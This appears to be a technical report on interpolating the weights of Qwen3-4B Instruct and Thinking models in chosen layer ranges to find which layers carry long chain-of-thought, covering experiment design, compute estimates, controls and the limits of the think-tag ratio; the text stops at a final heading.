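# Finding which transformer layers carry long chain-of-thought by interpolating only some of them

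## Instruct models, Thinking models and what happens when their weights are mixed

Model interpolation builds a new neural network by averaging the weights, or learned numbers, of two existing ones. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to pairs of related language models that differ mainly in how they answer questions. One answers more or less directly, while the other first writes out a long stretch of reasoning. The mixed model's behavior usually falls somewhere in between.

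A language model is a stack of similar blocks called layers. An experimenter can mix the two models in only some layers, leave the others as they are in the direct-answering model, and see whether long reasoning appears. If it appears when the upper layers are mixed but not when the lower layers are, that is a clue to which layers are responsible for it. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what ordinary, whole-network interpolation does, so that comes first.

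### Layers and the residual stream

These models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Each token position has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which at first represents only the token itself. The layers update this vector one after another. Researchers call it the residual stream because each layer adds to the vector and leaves what was there in place.

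Within a layer, attention comes first. For each position it compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions, computes how relevant each of them is, and adds a mix of information from them, weighted by relevance. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. After it comes the feed-forward network, which treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses some entries and passes others on, multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length, and adds the result. With *h* for the vector that enters the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, this is

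h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 such layers, counted here from 0 to 35. Most of the evidence on layer ranges comes from it.

Partial mixing is possible because all layers read from and write to the same vector, the residual stream, so a layer from one model can sit between the layers of a close relative without an adapter. This also makes the results harder to interpret. Layer 20 works on whatever layers 0 to 19 have written to the stream, so changing an early layer affects every later one, including layers whose weights are unchanged.

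### Long chain-of-thought, and the siblings that differ in it

A chain-of-thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *QA-Merging* (2026) distinguishes a long form from a short one. The long form is detailed and reflective, which helps on complex questions but takes time and tokens. The short form is concise or skips straight to the answer, and it can fail on problems that need many steps. In many current models, the long form has a fixed layout in which the model writes its reasoning, then a special tag that closes the thinking section, then the answer.

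An example comes from *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 and supplies the central data on this subject. The prompt asked the model whether it considered itself smart and allowed three fixed replies. The Instruct model replied, "My answer is maybe." The Thinking model gave the same reply after writing nearly 200 words about what the user might want.

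In this report, an "Instruct model" is a model post-trained to answer directly, with short or no visible reasoning, and a "Thinking model" is a sibling of the same architecture post-trained to write a long chain-of-thought before its answer. Both come from one pretrained network, which developers train to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. According to the generic account in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), developers make the Instruct model by fine-tuning the pretrained network on examples of instructions and good responses. They make the Thinking model by further training either the pretrained network or the Instruct model on reasoning data and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The recipe for any particular pair may differ.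 The most important pair in this report is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507.

### The interpolation formula

If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the interpolated model is

θ(λ) = λ · θ_Thinking + (1 − λ) · θ_Instruct

where λ, the mixing weight, is the share of the Thinking model. At λ = 0 the result is the pure Instruct model, at λ = 1 the pure Thinking model. Take a single weight that is 0.40 in the Instruct model and 0.50 in the Thinking model. At λ = 0.8 it becomes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48. The same operation runs over all four billion weights, with no training and no data.

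The pretrained base model does not appear in the formula. Many other merging methods need it because they work with task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. If the weight in the example was 0.30 in the base, the two differences are 0.20 and 0.10, and 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 is again 0.48. Wu and colleagues show that the base cancels, whatever its value, because the two shares add up to one.

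Moonshot AI had already mixed long and short reasoners this way with Kimi k1.5, averaging the weights of a model that writes long chains of thought and one that writes short ones. Wu and colleagues class this as interpolation at λ = 0.5. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the merged model used tokens far more efficiently than the long-reasoning original and lost little performance.

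Studies disagree on whether more elaborate merging methods do better than plain interpolation. Wu and colleagues report that plain interpolation at λ = 0.8 beat the best of them by 10.9 points on a mathematics benchmark. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, compared seven methods across a range of strengths and found that most lie on about the same curve of accuracy against length. By both accounts plain interpolation performs little worse, if at all, and it is by far the easiest method to apply to a chosen set of layers.

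### Why such an average works at all

It is not obvious that mixing weights should work, because averaging the weights of two networks is different from averaging their outputs. A signal passes through many weights in succession, and their effects multiply. For example, a toy network might multiply its input first by *u* and then by *v*. If model A has u = 1 and v = 3, and model B has u = 3 and v = 1, both return three times the input. Averaging their weights gives u = v = 2, and the resulting network returns four times the input. If B is closer to A, with u = 1.1 and v = 2.9, the averaged network returns 3.0975 times the input, while the average of the two outputs is 3.095 times the input. In this toy case, the difference is proportional to the product of the two weight differences, so it shrinks quickly as the models get closer.

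Real networks behave in a broadly similar way. In the favourable case, called linear mode connectivity, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) stays low along the entire straight line between two models. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random starting weights, on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of the networks on the line between the two results. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. For every architecture except the smallest, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing.

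Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before splitting it into copies, and the barrier disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for a small network, ResNet-20, and about 20% was enough for the larger ResNet-50. Giving the copies a full-length training run after the split did not change the barrier in the two networks they tested, which suggests that the late copies did not stay connected only because they had less time to drift apart.

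Networks with no shared history are harder to average. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing its output, so the seventeenth neuron in one network may be unrelated to the seventeenth in another, and researchers have to match the neurons before averaging. In *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), narrow image networks still had large barriers between them after matching.

An Instruct model and its Thinking sibling share all of their pretraining and split only late in training. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models from the Qwen3-4B family using a quantity σ that falls as two models grow more alike. They found a σ of 0.0269 between the Instruct and Thinking models, 0.0562 between the Instruct model and the pretrained base, and 0.0638 between the Thinking model and the base. By this measure, the siblings are more than twice as close to each other as either is to the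 base, which would also fit a shared stage of post-training.

By one measure, however, the two models are more than twelve times as far apart as models that people usually average. Lan and colleagues found that the length of the difference between the two sets of weights was 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weights, compared with 0.55% and 0.64% for two ordinary merges that had worked well in earlier research. They also point out that most evidence for linear mode connectivity concerns models that differ in what they know, or just in their random seeds, whereas these two differ in how they produce an answer. For that reason, they expected problems along the line between the two sets of weights, but found none.

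Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that interpolation is safe for such pairs, but it assumes linear mode connectivity and does not establish it for every pair. The proof starts from an earlier result that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint remain in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The Instruct and Thinking models share a checkpoint, so they share a basin. But a connected region can be shaped like a crescent, and a straight line between the tips of a crescent runs outside it. The proof therefore also assumes that the basin is roughly convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is very nearly the conclusion it is meant to prove.

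Yang and colleagues' supporting measurement, a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models in every layer, does not settle the matter either. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 can still be a relative distance of about 14% apart, nearly double what Lan and colleagues measured.

Some pairs also appear to mix badly, so a given pair has to be tested by mixing it. *Ada-R1* (2025) reports that the available short-reasoning models tend to lie far from the base and make merging with a long reasoner unstable. It instead uses a short-reasoning model made by fine-tuning the long reasoner on a small set of brief solutions.

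### The sweep from λ = 0 to λ = 1

Wu and colleagues did this for the Qwen3-4B pair at several values of λ. The table gives their results on AIME'25, the 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition. They sampled 64 answers per problem. Mean@64 is the average accuracy over those answers, and Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The think ratio is the share of responses that contain the tag closing the thinking section. It is an imperfect sign of reasoning because a model can reason at length without writing the tag.

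| λ | Mean@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Average tokens | Think ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6 | 76.7 | 15,097 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 16,794 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 12,448 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 11,189 | 59.6 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 12,681 | 100.0 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 17,574 | 99.9 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4 | 90.0 | 22,813 | 99.9 |

The think ratio stays at or near zero up to λ = 0.4 and reaches 100% by λ = 0.6. Based on this pattern, Wu and colleagues divide the interpolation between the two models into three stages.

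Below λ = 0.4 the Instruct model dominates. Almost no response contains the closing tag, but Pass@64 rises from 76.7% to 90.0% by λ = 0.4, which is four more problems out of 30, and average accuracy gains about nine points. Wu and colleagues describe this as a stage of growing length, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, average output grows from 1,174 tokens to 6,492. In their AIME'25 results, however, average output falls after λ = 0.2, from 16,794 tokens to 12,448. The Instruct model alone averages about 15,000 tokens a problem on AIME'25, without ever writing the tag.

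The tag starts to appear between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. It is in 59.6% of responses at the midpoint and in all of them at 0.6. Over the same range, average accuracy on AIME'25 rises from 55.8% to 71.0%, while Pass@64 stays the same and response length hardly changes. The mixture at λ = 0.4 could therefore already solve 27 of the 30 problems in at least one of 64 attempts, and the mixture at 0.6 solves them more often.

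Above λ = 0.6, every response has a thinking section, and the sections grow from 12,681 tokens to 22,813. Wu and colleagues describe diminishing returns in this range. That is fair from 0.8 to 1, since the mixture at 0.8 matches the Thinking model's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens. Between 0.6 and 0.8, though, accuracy on AIME'25 still rises by 9.5 points. The 0.8 mixture's lead over the pure Thinking model, a tenth of a point on average and a single problem on Pass@64, is too small to be meaningful.

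The stages look less distinct on the other benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, most of the improvement comes before the mixture adopts the Thinking model's layout. Accuracy rises from 41.3% at λ = 0 to 61.3% at λ = 0.4, where only 4% of responses contain the tag, and then climbs slowly to 66.2%. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.4, average output also grows tenfold, from 570 tokens to 5,634.

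On IFEval, the Instruct model scores 83.5% and the Thinking model 86.6%, but their mixture at λ = 0.5 scores only 68.8%, about 16 points below the average of the two. This is a barrier in the middle of the line, measured in accuracy instead of loss, even though people cite this pair as well connected. Wu and colleagues attribute the early part of the drop to questions that restrict the length of the answer. Lan and colleagues saw a similar decline in creative writing at some mixing strengths and traced it mostly to formatting that jumbled the direct and reasoning styles. The mixtures still produce coherent text, but they do not always perform as well as the original models.

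### The same change in other models and other hands

The three stages also appear in larger and unrelated models, but at different values of λ. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a tenth of its 30 billion weights for each token, Wu and colleagues place the middle stage between 0.5 and 0.8. The think ratio on AIME'25 is 1.5% at λ = 0.55, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, they mixed Meta's Instruct model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same architecture, and the middle stage runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The same λ can therefore produce different behavior in different pairs. At λ = 0.5, the mixture of small Qwen models reasons inside tags more than half the time, while the mixture of large ones hardly ever does.

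Lan and colleagues worked with the same two Qwen pairs and found the same kind of sudden change, but put it between λ = 0.6 and 0.7 for both sizes. For the 4B pair, this is higher than the middle stage of 0.4 to 0.6 that Wu and colleagues reported. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group tracked. Lan and colleagues located the change by accuracy and token count, while Wu and colleagues drew their boundaries largely by the closing tag. In Wu and colleagues' data too, accuracy and length on AIME'25 keep rising steeply between 0.6 and 0.8, so the tag appears at a lower λ than the Thinking model's full length and accuracy.

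The change also comes later on harder problems. Lan and colleagues went through the critical interval in steps of 0.01, repeating each experiment 20 times. For the 30B pair, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on the 2024 AIME and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the more difficult 2025 AIME. On HMMT25, which is harder still, improvement began only around 0.69. The think ratio follows the same tendency in Yang and colleagues' sweep of the 4B pair. At λ = 0.5, it is 83% on grade-school problems, 72% on MATH-500 and about 50% on the two AIME sets.

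Lan and colleagues suggest that moving along λ resembles stepping through the checkpoints of a training run that gradually turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. This would explain the abrupt changes along λ, since abilities often emerge suddenly during training. It would also explain why some mixtures match the Thinking model with shorter outputs, since they would correspond to earlier checkpoints, before training lengthened the outputs further. They acknowledge that this analogy has no mathematical foundation so far and that the Qwen developers did not train the models along such a path.

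In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) separately tested one mixture of the Qwen3-4B pair, at λ = 0.6, on mathematics problems chosen because models differ widely in how many tokens they use on them. The Instruct model solved 13.5% with 11,859 tokens on average, the Thinking model 22.0% with 27,238, and the mixture 20.0% with 12,092. The mixture thus recovered about three quarters of the accuracy gain with under 2% of the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues' mixture at the same λ similarly closed 72% of the accuracy gap on AIME'25, with fewer tokens than the Instruct model.

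### One λ for every layer

All of these sweeps use the same λ in every layer, from layer 0 to layer 35, so a jump in the think ratio at λ = 0.5 doesn't show which layers caused it.

Comparing the weights alone gives conflicting hints. Lan and colleagues found that the differences between the Instruct and Thinking models are spread densely over the parameters. When they discarded a random half of the differences and scaled up the rest, the model lost nearly all its language ability. They conclude that deep thinking is a coordinated adjustment of the whole network, not a plug-in module. Yang and colleagues found that the models differ most in the middle-to-deep layers, and take this as a sign that the reasoning ability lies there. Both findings concern how far the weights moved in training, which is a poor guide to how much each change affects the model's output.

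A more direct approach is to let λ vary with depth. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) replaces the single λ with a separate value for each of the L layers, λ₁ to λ_L, on the grounds that layers differ in function. The method is meant to produce a better merged model, but the same notation also describes an experiment. Setting λ to 0.8 in some layers and to 0 in all the others can test whether every layer contributes equally to the change from direct answers to long reasoning or whether some depths account for most of it, a question the whole-model sweep leaves open.

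## Designing the experiment: models, layer ranges and controls

Interpolating only some of the layers takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide which layers to interpolate, which weights to keep in the others, and what to compare the resulting model with. Researchers faced most of these decisions in earlier experiments, where they moved weights between related networks for other purposes.

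### Earlier experiments: resetting, grafting and swapping

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved the random starting weights of several image classifiers, trained the networks, and then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the classifier, while resetting any other layer did little harm. How far a layer's weights had moved in training did not obviously predict which layers mattered. A 152-layer network performed badly when all the individually harmless layers were reset together, although a different grouping allowed about half of the layers to be reset at once. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) later applied the same kind of reset to trained agents.

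A reset is a test of necessity: if performance collapses, the network needed what that layer had learned. The opposite test adds trained weights to a network that lacks an ability and checks whether the ability appears, which makes it a test of sufficiency. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, called this grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on tasks such as sentiment analysis, then copied a selection of the fine-tuned weights onto the pretrained original:

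θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained

Here γ is a mask with a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Panigrahi and colleagues chose the mask by optimization and recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance with 0.01% of the weights. Random masks of that size did much worse, as did masks of the weights that had changed most. However, models fine-tuned with AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, contained no such tiny region unless training also penalized changes to the weights. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) refined the search for masks and used it to merge models. Its masks did about as well as the earlier ones on language tasks and gave better merged models on vision tasks.

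Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, swapped whole layers between fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained each copy, or expert, either on mathematics problems in English or on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. A mathematics expert kept its gains when they reset its first five and last two layers to their pretrained values, so they could replace those layers with a language expert's. On grade-school mathematics in the four languages, the hybrids beat both the individual experts and plain averaging by 10% on average. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, compared several ways of combining mathematics and language skills and found that ordinary fine-tuning followed by a layer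 swap did best on average.

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to long chains of thought. They trained copies of the Qwen3-8B base model to reason in six languages. They then replaced ten consecutive layers of the French model with those of the English model, which reasoned better, trying seven positions for this window. For each position they measured accuracy and the share of reasoning that was still in French. Accuracy rose materially only when the window included the middle layers, and the reasoning stayed French only if the window ended by layer 22. Layers 13 to 22 met both conditions. In the Chinese model, though, swapping the same layers made about 60% of the reasoning revert to English, so they had to end the window at layer 20. A range that works for one pair of models may therefore need adjusting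 for another, even when both pairs come from the same base model.

### Choosing and checking the two models

Each weight in one model needs a counterpart in the other, so the Instruct and Thinking models must have the same depth, width and number of attention heads. The configuration files published with the weights show whether these match. *GRIP* (Wu and Lin, 2026) states the same requirement for its method of mixing related Qwen3-4B models. The models must also share their pretraining, because averaging unrelated networks rarely produces a working model.

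The tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, needs a separate check. Each token number has its own vector, stored as a row in the embedding table. Averaging row 5,000 of one model with row 5,000 of the other makes sense only if both rows represent the same token.

The chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In some reasoning models, the template ends by opening a thinking section. A hybrid given such a template starts its reply inside a thinking section, which could raise the think ratio even if the mixed layers had no effect. It is safest to give all hybrids the Instruct model's template, then repeat a few settings with the Thinking model's template. The Llama pair that Wu and colleagues used needs particular care because its Thinking model comes from DeepSeek, which has its own chat format.

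The host should also be a model that does not already think at length. Wu and colleagues mixed all layers of the Thinking model, at λ = 0.8, with each of three partners: the Instruct model, the pretrained base, and the original Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without thinking. All three mixtures wrote thinking sections on practically every AIME'25 problem, and average accuracy was 80.5% with the Instruct model, 81.9% with the original Qwen3-4B and 67.7% with the base. The base is a poor host because it lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to depth, as is the original Qwen3-4B because it can already write thinking sections, so finding them in a hybrid would prove little. The Instruct model never writes the closing tag on the benchmarks they used, so any increase is easy to interpret.

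### Choosing λ

The mixing weight inside the range should be a value from the whole-model sweep at which the full mixture clearly behaves like the Thinking model. Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.8, where the full mixture is as accurate as the Thinking model and takes less compute to test.

The results would be fragile if λ were near the sudden change, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for the Qwen3-4B pair. If an experimenter chose λ = 0.5 and then reset a third of the layers to Instruct, the average mixing weight over all 36 layers would fall to 0.33, where a uniform mixture almost never writes the tag. Thinking might then disappear whichever third they reset, which would make every third look essential.

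Even λ = 0.8 does not avoid the problem completely. Interpolating two thirds of the layers at λ = 0.8 gives an average λ of 0.53 across all layers, which is inside the zone of sudden change, while λ = 1 gives an average of 0.67. The main ranges are therefore worth repeating at λ = 1, where the experiment becomes a plain layer swap. A ranking of the ranges is much more convincing if it holds at both values.

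### Writing the layer mask

With a separate mixing weight for each layer *l*, the hybrid is

θ_l = λ_l · θ_Thinking,l + (1 − λ_l) · θ_Instruct,l

For a range [*a*, *b*] in an Instruct host, λ_l equals λ for layers *a* through *b*, inclusive, and 0 for all others. The range [12, 35] at λ = 0.8 gives twelve zeros followed by twenty-four entries of 0.8. This is the grafting mask, except that all the weights in a layer share one entry, which can be a fraction.

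The merging code loops through the model's named blocks of weights, reads the layer number in each name and applies that layer's λ. Mistakes are hard to notice because a wrongly merged hybrid of closely related models can still write fluent text. For example, the pseudocode that Bandarkar and colleagues published joins two conditions with "or" where their description calls for "and", so a literal copy would never create the averaged transition layers they describe.

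Two runs with greedy decoding catch most such errors. The hybrid should reproduce the Instruct model's output when λ_l = 0 in every layer, and the Thinking model's output when λ_l = 1 in every layer and the weights outside the layers also come from the Thinking model.

### Adding a range and taking it away

The same formula can test both sufficiency and necessity. Mixing a range of layers into an Instruct host tests whether that range is sufficient to produce long reasoning in that host. To test necessity, the experimenter starts from the Thinking model or a full mixture and sets λ_l to 0 in the chosen range. If the thinking sections disappear, the range was necessary in that model.

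The two directions can lead to different conclusions. If long reasoning requires changes in both the middle and the upper layers, each part is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either part can produce it alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one part at a time has no effect, and someone who ran only removals would wrongly dismiss both.

Wu and colleagues describe all their ranges as additions to an Instruct host, but some can also be read as removals from the full mixture. Mixing layers 12 to 35 at λ = 0.8 gives the same 36 layers as taking the full mixture and restoring layers 0 to 11 to Instruct. Likewise, mixing layers 0 to 23 is the same as restoring the last third. Counting the pure Instruct model and the full mixture, they ran seven of the eight possible combinations of thirds. They didn't mix the first and last thirds while keeping the middle third at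 Instruct, which is the only combination that directly tests whether the full mixture needs the middle third.

### Which ranges to run

Dividing the layers into thirds is a starting point that takes little compute, but the boundaries at layers 12 and 24 are arbitrary. If long reasoning depended on layers 20 to 27 together, no single third would contain all of them.

A prefix (layer 0 up to some layer) or a suffix (some layer up to layer 35) can grow one layer at a time, so a jump in the results between neighboring settings points to a particular depth. But longer ranges also contain more of the Thinking model, so the jump may reflect the total amount instead of the last layer added. A sliding window avoids this problem by keeping the number of layers fixed, but it will fail at every position if it is narrower than the set of layers that long reasoning requires. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge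 that they did not search the positions and widths of their window exhaustively.

A 36-layer model has 36 · 37 / 2 = 666 contiguous ranges, and running all of them covers every width and position. No contiguous range can skip a block in the middle. To test combinations with gaps, the experimenter can divide the layers into *k* blocks and run all 2^k combinations. These runs also show interactions, which are the differences between the joint effect of two ranges and the sum of their separate effects.

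The compute needed rises quickly. The table is based on 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME'25 problems, with 17,574 tokens per answer, the average for the full mixture at λ = 0.8. One setting therefore requires 30 · 64 · 17,574 tokens, or about 34 million.

| Ranges for 36 layers | Settings | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate thirds | 3 | 101 million |
| All combinations of three thirds | 8 | 270 million |
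| Windows of 12 layers, moved one layer at a time | 25 | 844 million |
| All combinations of six blocks of 6 layers | 64 | 2.2 billion |
| All prefixes and suffixes | 71 | 2.4 billion |
| All contiguous ranges | 666 | 22 billion |
| All combinations of single layers | about 69 billion | about 2.3 quintillion |

Actual token use depends on how much the hybrids write. Wu and colleagues' five partial ranges took about 190 million tokens, judging by the average lengths they report, which is somewhat more than the table's assumption would give. Their slides list "80k" beside AIME'25, apparently the limit on response length. A hybrid that always reached that limit would use 154 million tokens in a single setting.

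In about 42 hours on eight H200 processors, So and colleagues trained their mixing weights while their models wrote at most 3.9 billion tokens. At that rate, 22 billion tokens would take roughly ten days. The estimate is rough because their run also included training and its responses were shorter.

### A cheaper search, from coarse to fine

Most of the 666 ranges would be nearly identical to their neighbors, so a search can start with few answers and widely spaced boundaries. With 8 answers per problem in place of 64, one setting costs about 4.2 million tokens. A possible plan has four steps:

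1. Run all eight combinations of thirds with 8 answers per problem (34 million tokens).
2. Run prefixes and suffixes with boundaries every three layers, which makes 23 settings (97 million).
3. Move the boundary one layer at a time around the steepest change, in about ten settings (42 million).
4. Run the most informative settings and the controls, about twelve in all, with 64 new answers per problem (405 million).

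The total is about 580 million tokens, under 3% of what testing all the contiguous ranges would take. The last step uses new answers because the best of many noisy settings probably scored highest partly by luck. Repeatedly halving the range would take even fewer tokens, but it works only if adding Thinking layers never reduces thinking, and Zhang and colleagues' joint resets give reason to doubt that effects combine so simply.

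Screening on tasks with shorter answers can reduce the number of tokens needed. IFEval has about 500 prompts, and the full mixture at λ = 0.8 averages 1,556 tokens per answer, so generating 8 answers to each prompt takes about 6 million tokens. That is enough to see whether a range produces thinking sections, but not whether it helps with hard mathematics.

Automatic search does not necessarily take less compute, and it addresses a different question. An evolutionary search by So and colleagues over mixing weights for separate parts of Qwen3-4B used 600 evaluations, almost as many as there are contiguous ranges. The search rewarded answers that were both correct and short, so a high mixing weight in a layer would show that the layer helped earn that reward, not that it caused long reasoning.

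### Controls

Suppose that mixing layers 12 to 35 produces long reasoning and mixing layers 0 to 11 does not. Depth could explain the difference, but so could the number of layers, since the upper range has twice as many. A first control is to mix 24 layers scattered through the network, repeating this with several random selections in case one is unusual. However, scattering adds borders between Instruct and mixed layers. The range [12, 35] has one border, while 24 scattered layers can have up to 24, and at each border the output of one model's layer enters a layer that was trained alongside different neighbors. Bandarkar and colleagues put averaged layers at the borders as a precaution and found no significant benefit, but they attribute this to the short fine-tuning of their experts. Scattering blocks of three or four layers instead of single layers would reduce the number of borders.

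The ranges may also differ in how far training moved their weights. The size of the change that a range R introduces is

d(R) = λ · √( Σ_{l in R} ‖θ_Thinking,l − θ_Instruct,l‖² )

where ‖·‖ is the length of the difference between the two models in layer *l*. If this length is 1.2 for the middle third and 1.0 for the first third, then λ = 0.8 in the middle introduces a change of 0.96, and the first third needs λ = 0.96 to match it. This control matters for the Qwen3-4B pair because, by Yang and colleagues' measurement, the siblings differ most in the middle-to-deep layers. In the language experiment, Lasbordes and colleagues found changes of comparable size at all depths, so size is unlikely to explain why their middle window worked.

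Another control takes the same layers from a different donor. When Lasbordes and colleagues replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French model with those from their German or Chinese model, average accuracy was 72.1% or 72.3%, about the same as the untouched French model's 72.4%. With the English donor, it was 74.7%. The improvement therefore depended on what the English layers had learned, not on disturbing the French ones. For an Instruct host, the pretrained base could serve as the comparison donor, at a lower λ because it is further from the Instruct model than the Thinking model is.

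Comparing models with the same average mixing weight tests whether it matters that the mixing is concentrated in certain layers. Mixing 24 layers at λ = 0.8 gives the same average as mixing all 36 at λ = 0.53, and mixing 12 layers at λ = 0.8 gives the same average as mixing all 36 at 0.27. If the evenly mixed model reasons just as much, there is little reason to attribute the reasoning to the chosen layers.

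Finally, the unmixed host needs to be run with the same sampling settings as the hybrids. Wu and colleagues sampled their mixtures with the Thinking model's settings but the Instruct model with its own, so the baseline differs from the hybrids in sampling settings as well as weights.

### The weights outside the layers

A transformer also has weights outside its layers. The embedding table gives each token its starting vector, a final normalization step rescales the residual stream after the last layer, and an output head scores every possible next token from the result. In Qwen3-4B, the embedding table and output head are tied, meaning they are the same matrix. The model scores a token by multiplying the final vector with that token's row. Mixing this matrix can therefore directly change the score of the closing thinking tag that the think ratio counts, even if all 36 layers remain pure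 Instruct.

So and colleagues give the tied matrix and the final normalization each their own mixing weight, in addition to those for the layers. Bandarkar and colleagues got their best results by averaging the outer weights of their two experts. That is reasonable for building a good model, but in an experiment about depth it would make it harder to tell which layers caused an effect.

For the partial ranges on Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues specify only that the remaining layers keep the Instruct model's parameters. It is unclear whether the tied matrix and the final normalization also keep them. The results for [0, 35] are identical to those of the whole-model mixture, down to the average token count, so the tied matrix and final normalization were probably mixed in that setting. If they kept their Instruct values in the partial ranges, then [12, 35] and [0, 35] differ in more than whether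 layers 0 to 11 are mixed.

A replication can avoid this by keeping the outer weights at Instruct in every range, including [0, 35]. Another run that mixes only the outer weights would show whether they affect the think ratio on their own.

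## Measuring thinking, accuracy and length

The experimenter uses each hybrid's large set of responses to measure whether the model reasoned at length, how often it was right and how much it wrote. The usual summary numbers can be misleading for all three, and the think ratio is especially risky for comparing layer ranges.

### The think ratio depends on a single token

The think ratio can miss a full deliberation. In an example from their appendix, Wu and colleagues asked the uniform mixture at λ = 0.4 whether it considered itself smart. It deliberated much as the Thinking model did, beginning with "Hmm", weighing the three permitted replies and settling on "maybe". But before its answer it wrote the tag that opens a tool call (a request to run an outside program) where the Thinking model writes the closing tag, so the response counts as not thinking.

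There are probably other cases like this. On IFEval, that mixture's responses average 6,492 tokens, about three times the Thinking model's 2,091, but only 1.6% of them contain the closing tag. Some of that length could be repetition, but much of it may be untagged deliberation.

A merge of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B pair, made by adding task vectors to the pretrained base, is a clearer case. On AIME'25 its think ratio is zero, meaning it never writes the think tag, but Wu and colleagues report that it averages 17,868 tokens and 79.8% accuracy. The Instruct model averages 7,694 tokens and 62.0% accuracy, and the Thinking model averages 19,227 tokens and 85.0%, so the merge covers more than three quarters of the gap between them on both measures.

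The tag can also appear without any thinking. Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, merged a Thai-language model with a DeepSeek reasoning model and noticed that the DeepSeek model sometimes wrote an empty thinking section. Their measure, think accuracy, therefore requires both the tags and some content between them. However, their published pseudocode only checks that the content's length is at least zero, which is also true of an empty section, so a replication should require a length greater than zero.

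### Why the tag is a problem for layer ranges

Every layer contributes to the final vector, which the output head uses to score the next token. The last few layers can change those scores most directly because few or no layers come after them.

Suppose a model has finished reasoning and has only two plausible next tokens, the closing tag and the tool-call tag. If the closing tag's score is 3 below the tool-call tag's, its probability is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. If its score is 1 above, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A small change in the last layers could therefore raise the think ratio from 5% to 73% without changing the reasoning text.

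A range that includes the last layers might therefore get a high think ratio just because it supplies the right tag, while a range that stops earlier might get a low one even if the hybrid reasons at length. In Wu and colleagues' ablation, mixing only the last third of the layers puts the tag in 31.2% of responses but leaves average length almost the same as the Instruct model's, so those tags may not indicate any extra thinking. The tool-call example can't show which layers choose the tag, because that mixture used λ = 0.4 at every layer.

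The last layers do not always have to come from the Thinking model for the tag to appear. Pipatanakul and colleagues reduced the reasoning model's share from 75% to 12.5% over roughly the last third of an 80-layer network, and think accuracy was still 100%. But they had already fine-tuned the Thai model on reasoning examples, and a version tuned this way reached 97.7% without merging. When they merged the original Thai model instead, think accuracy was 65.0%.

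A simple precaution is to count every special token that separates thinking from an answer, whatever its official purpose. This would catch the tool-call example, but not a response that moves from thinking to answering without any tag.

### Measuring thinking without the tag

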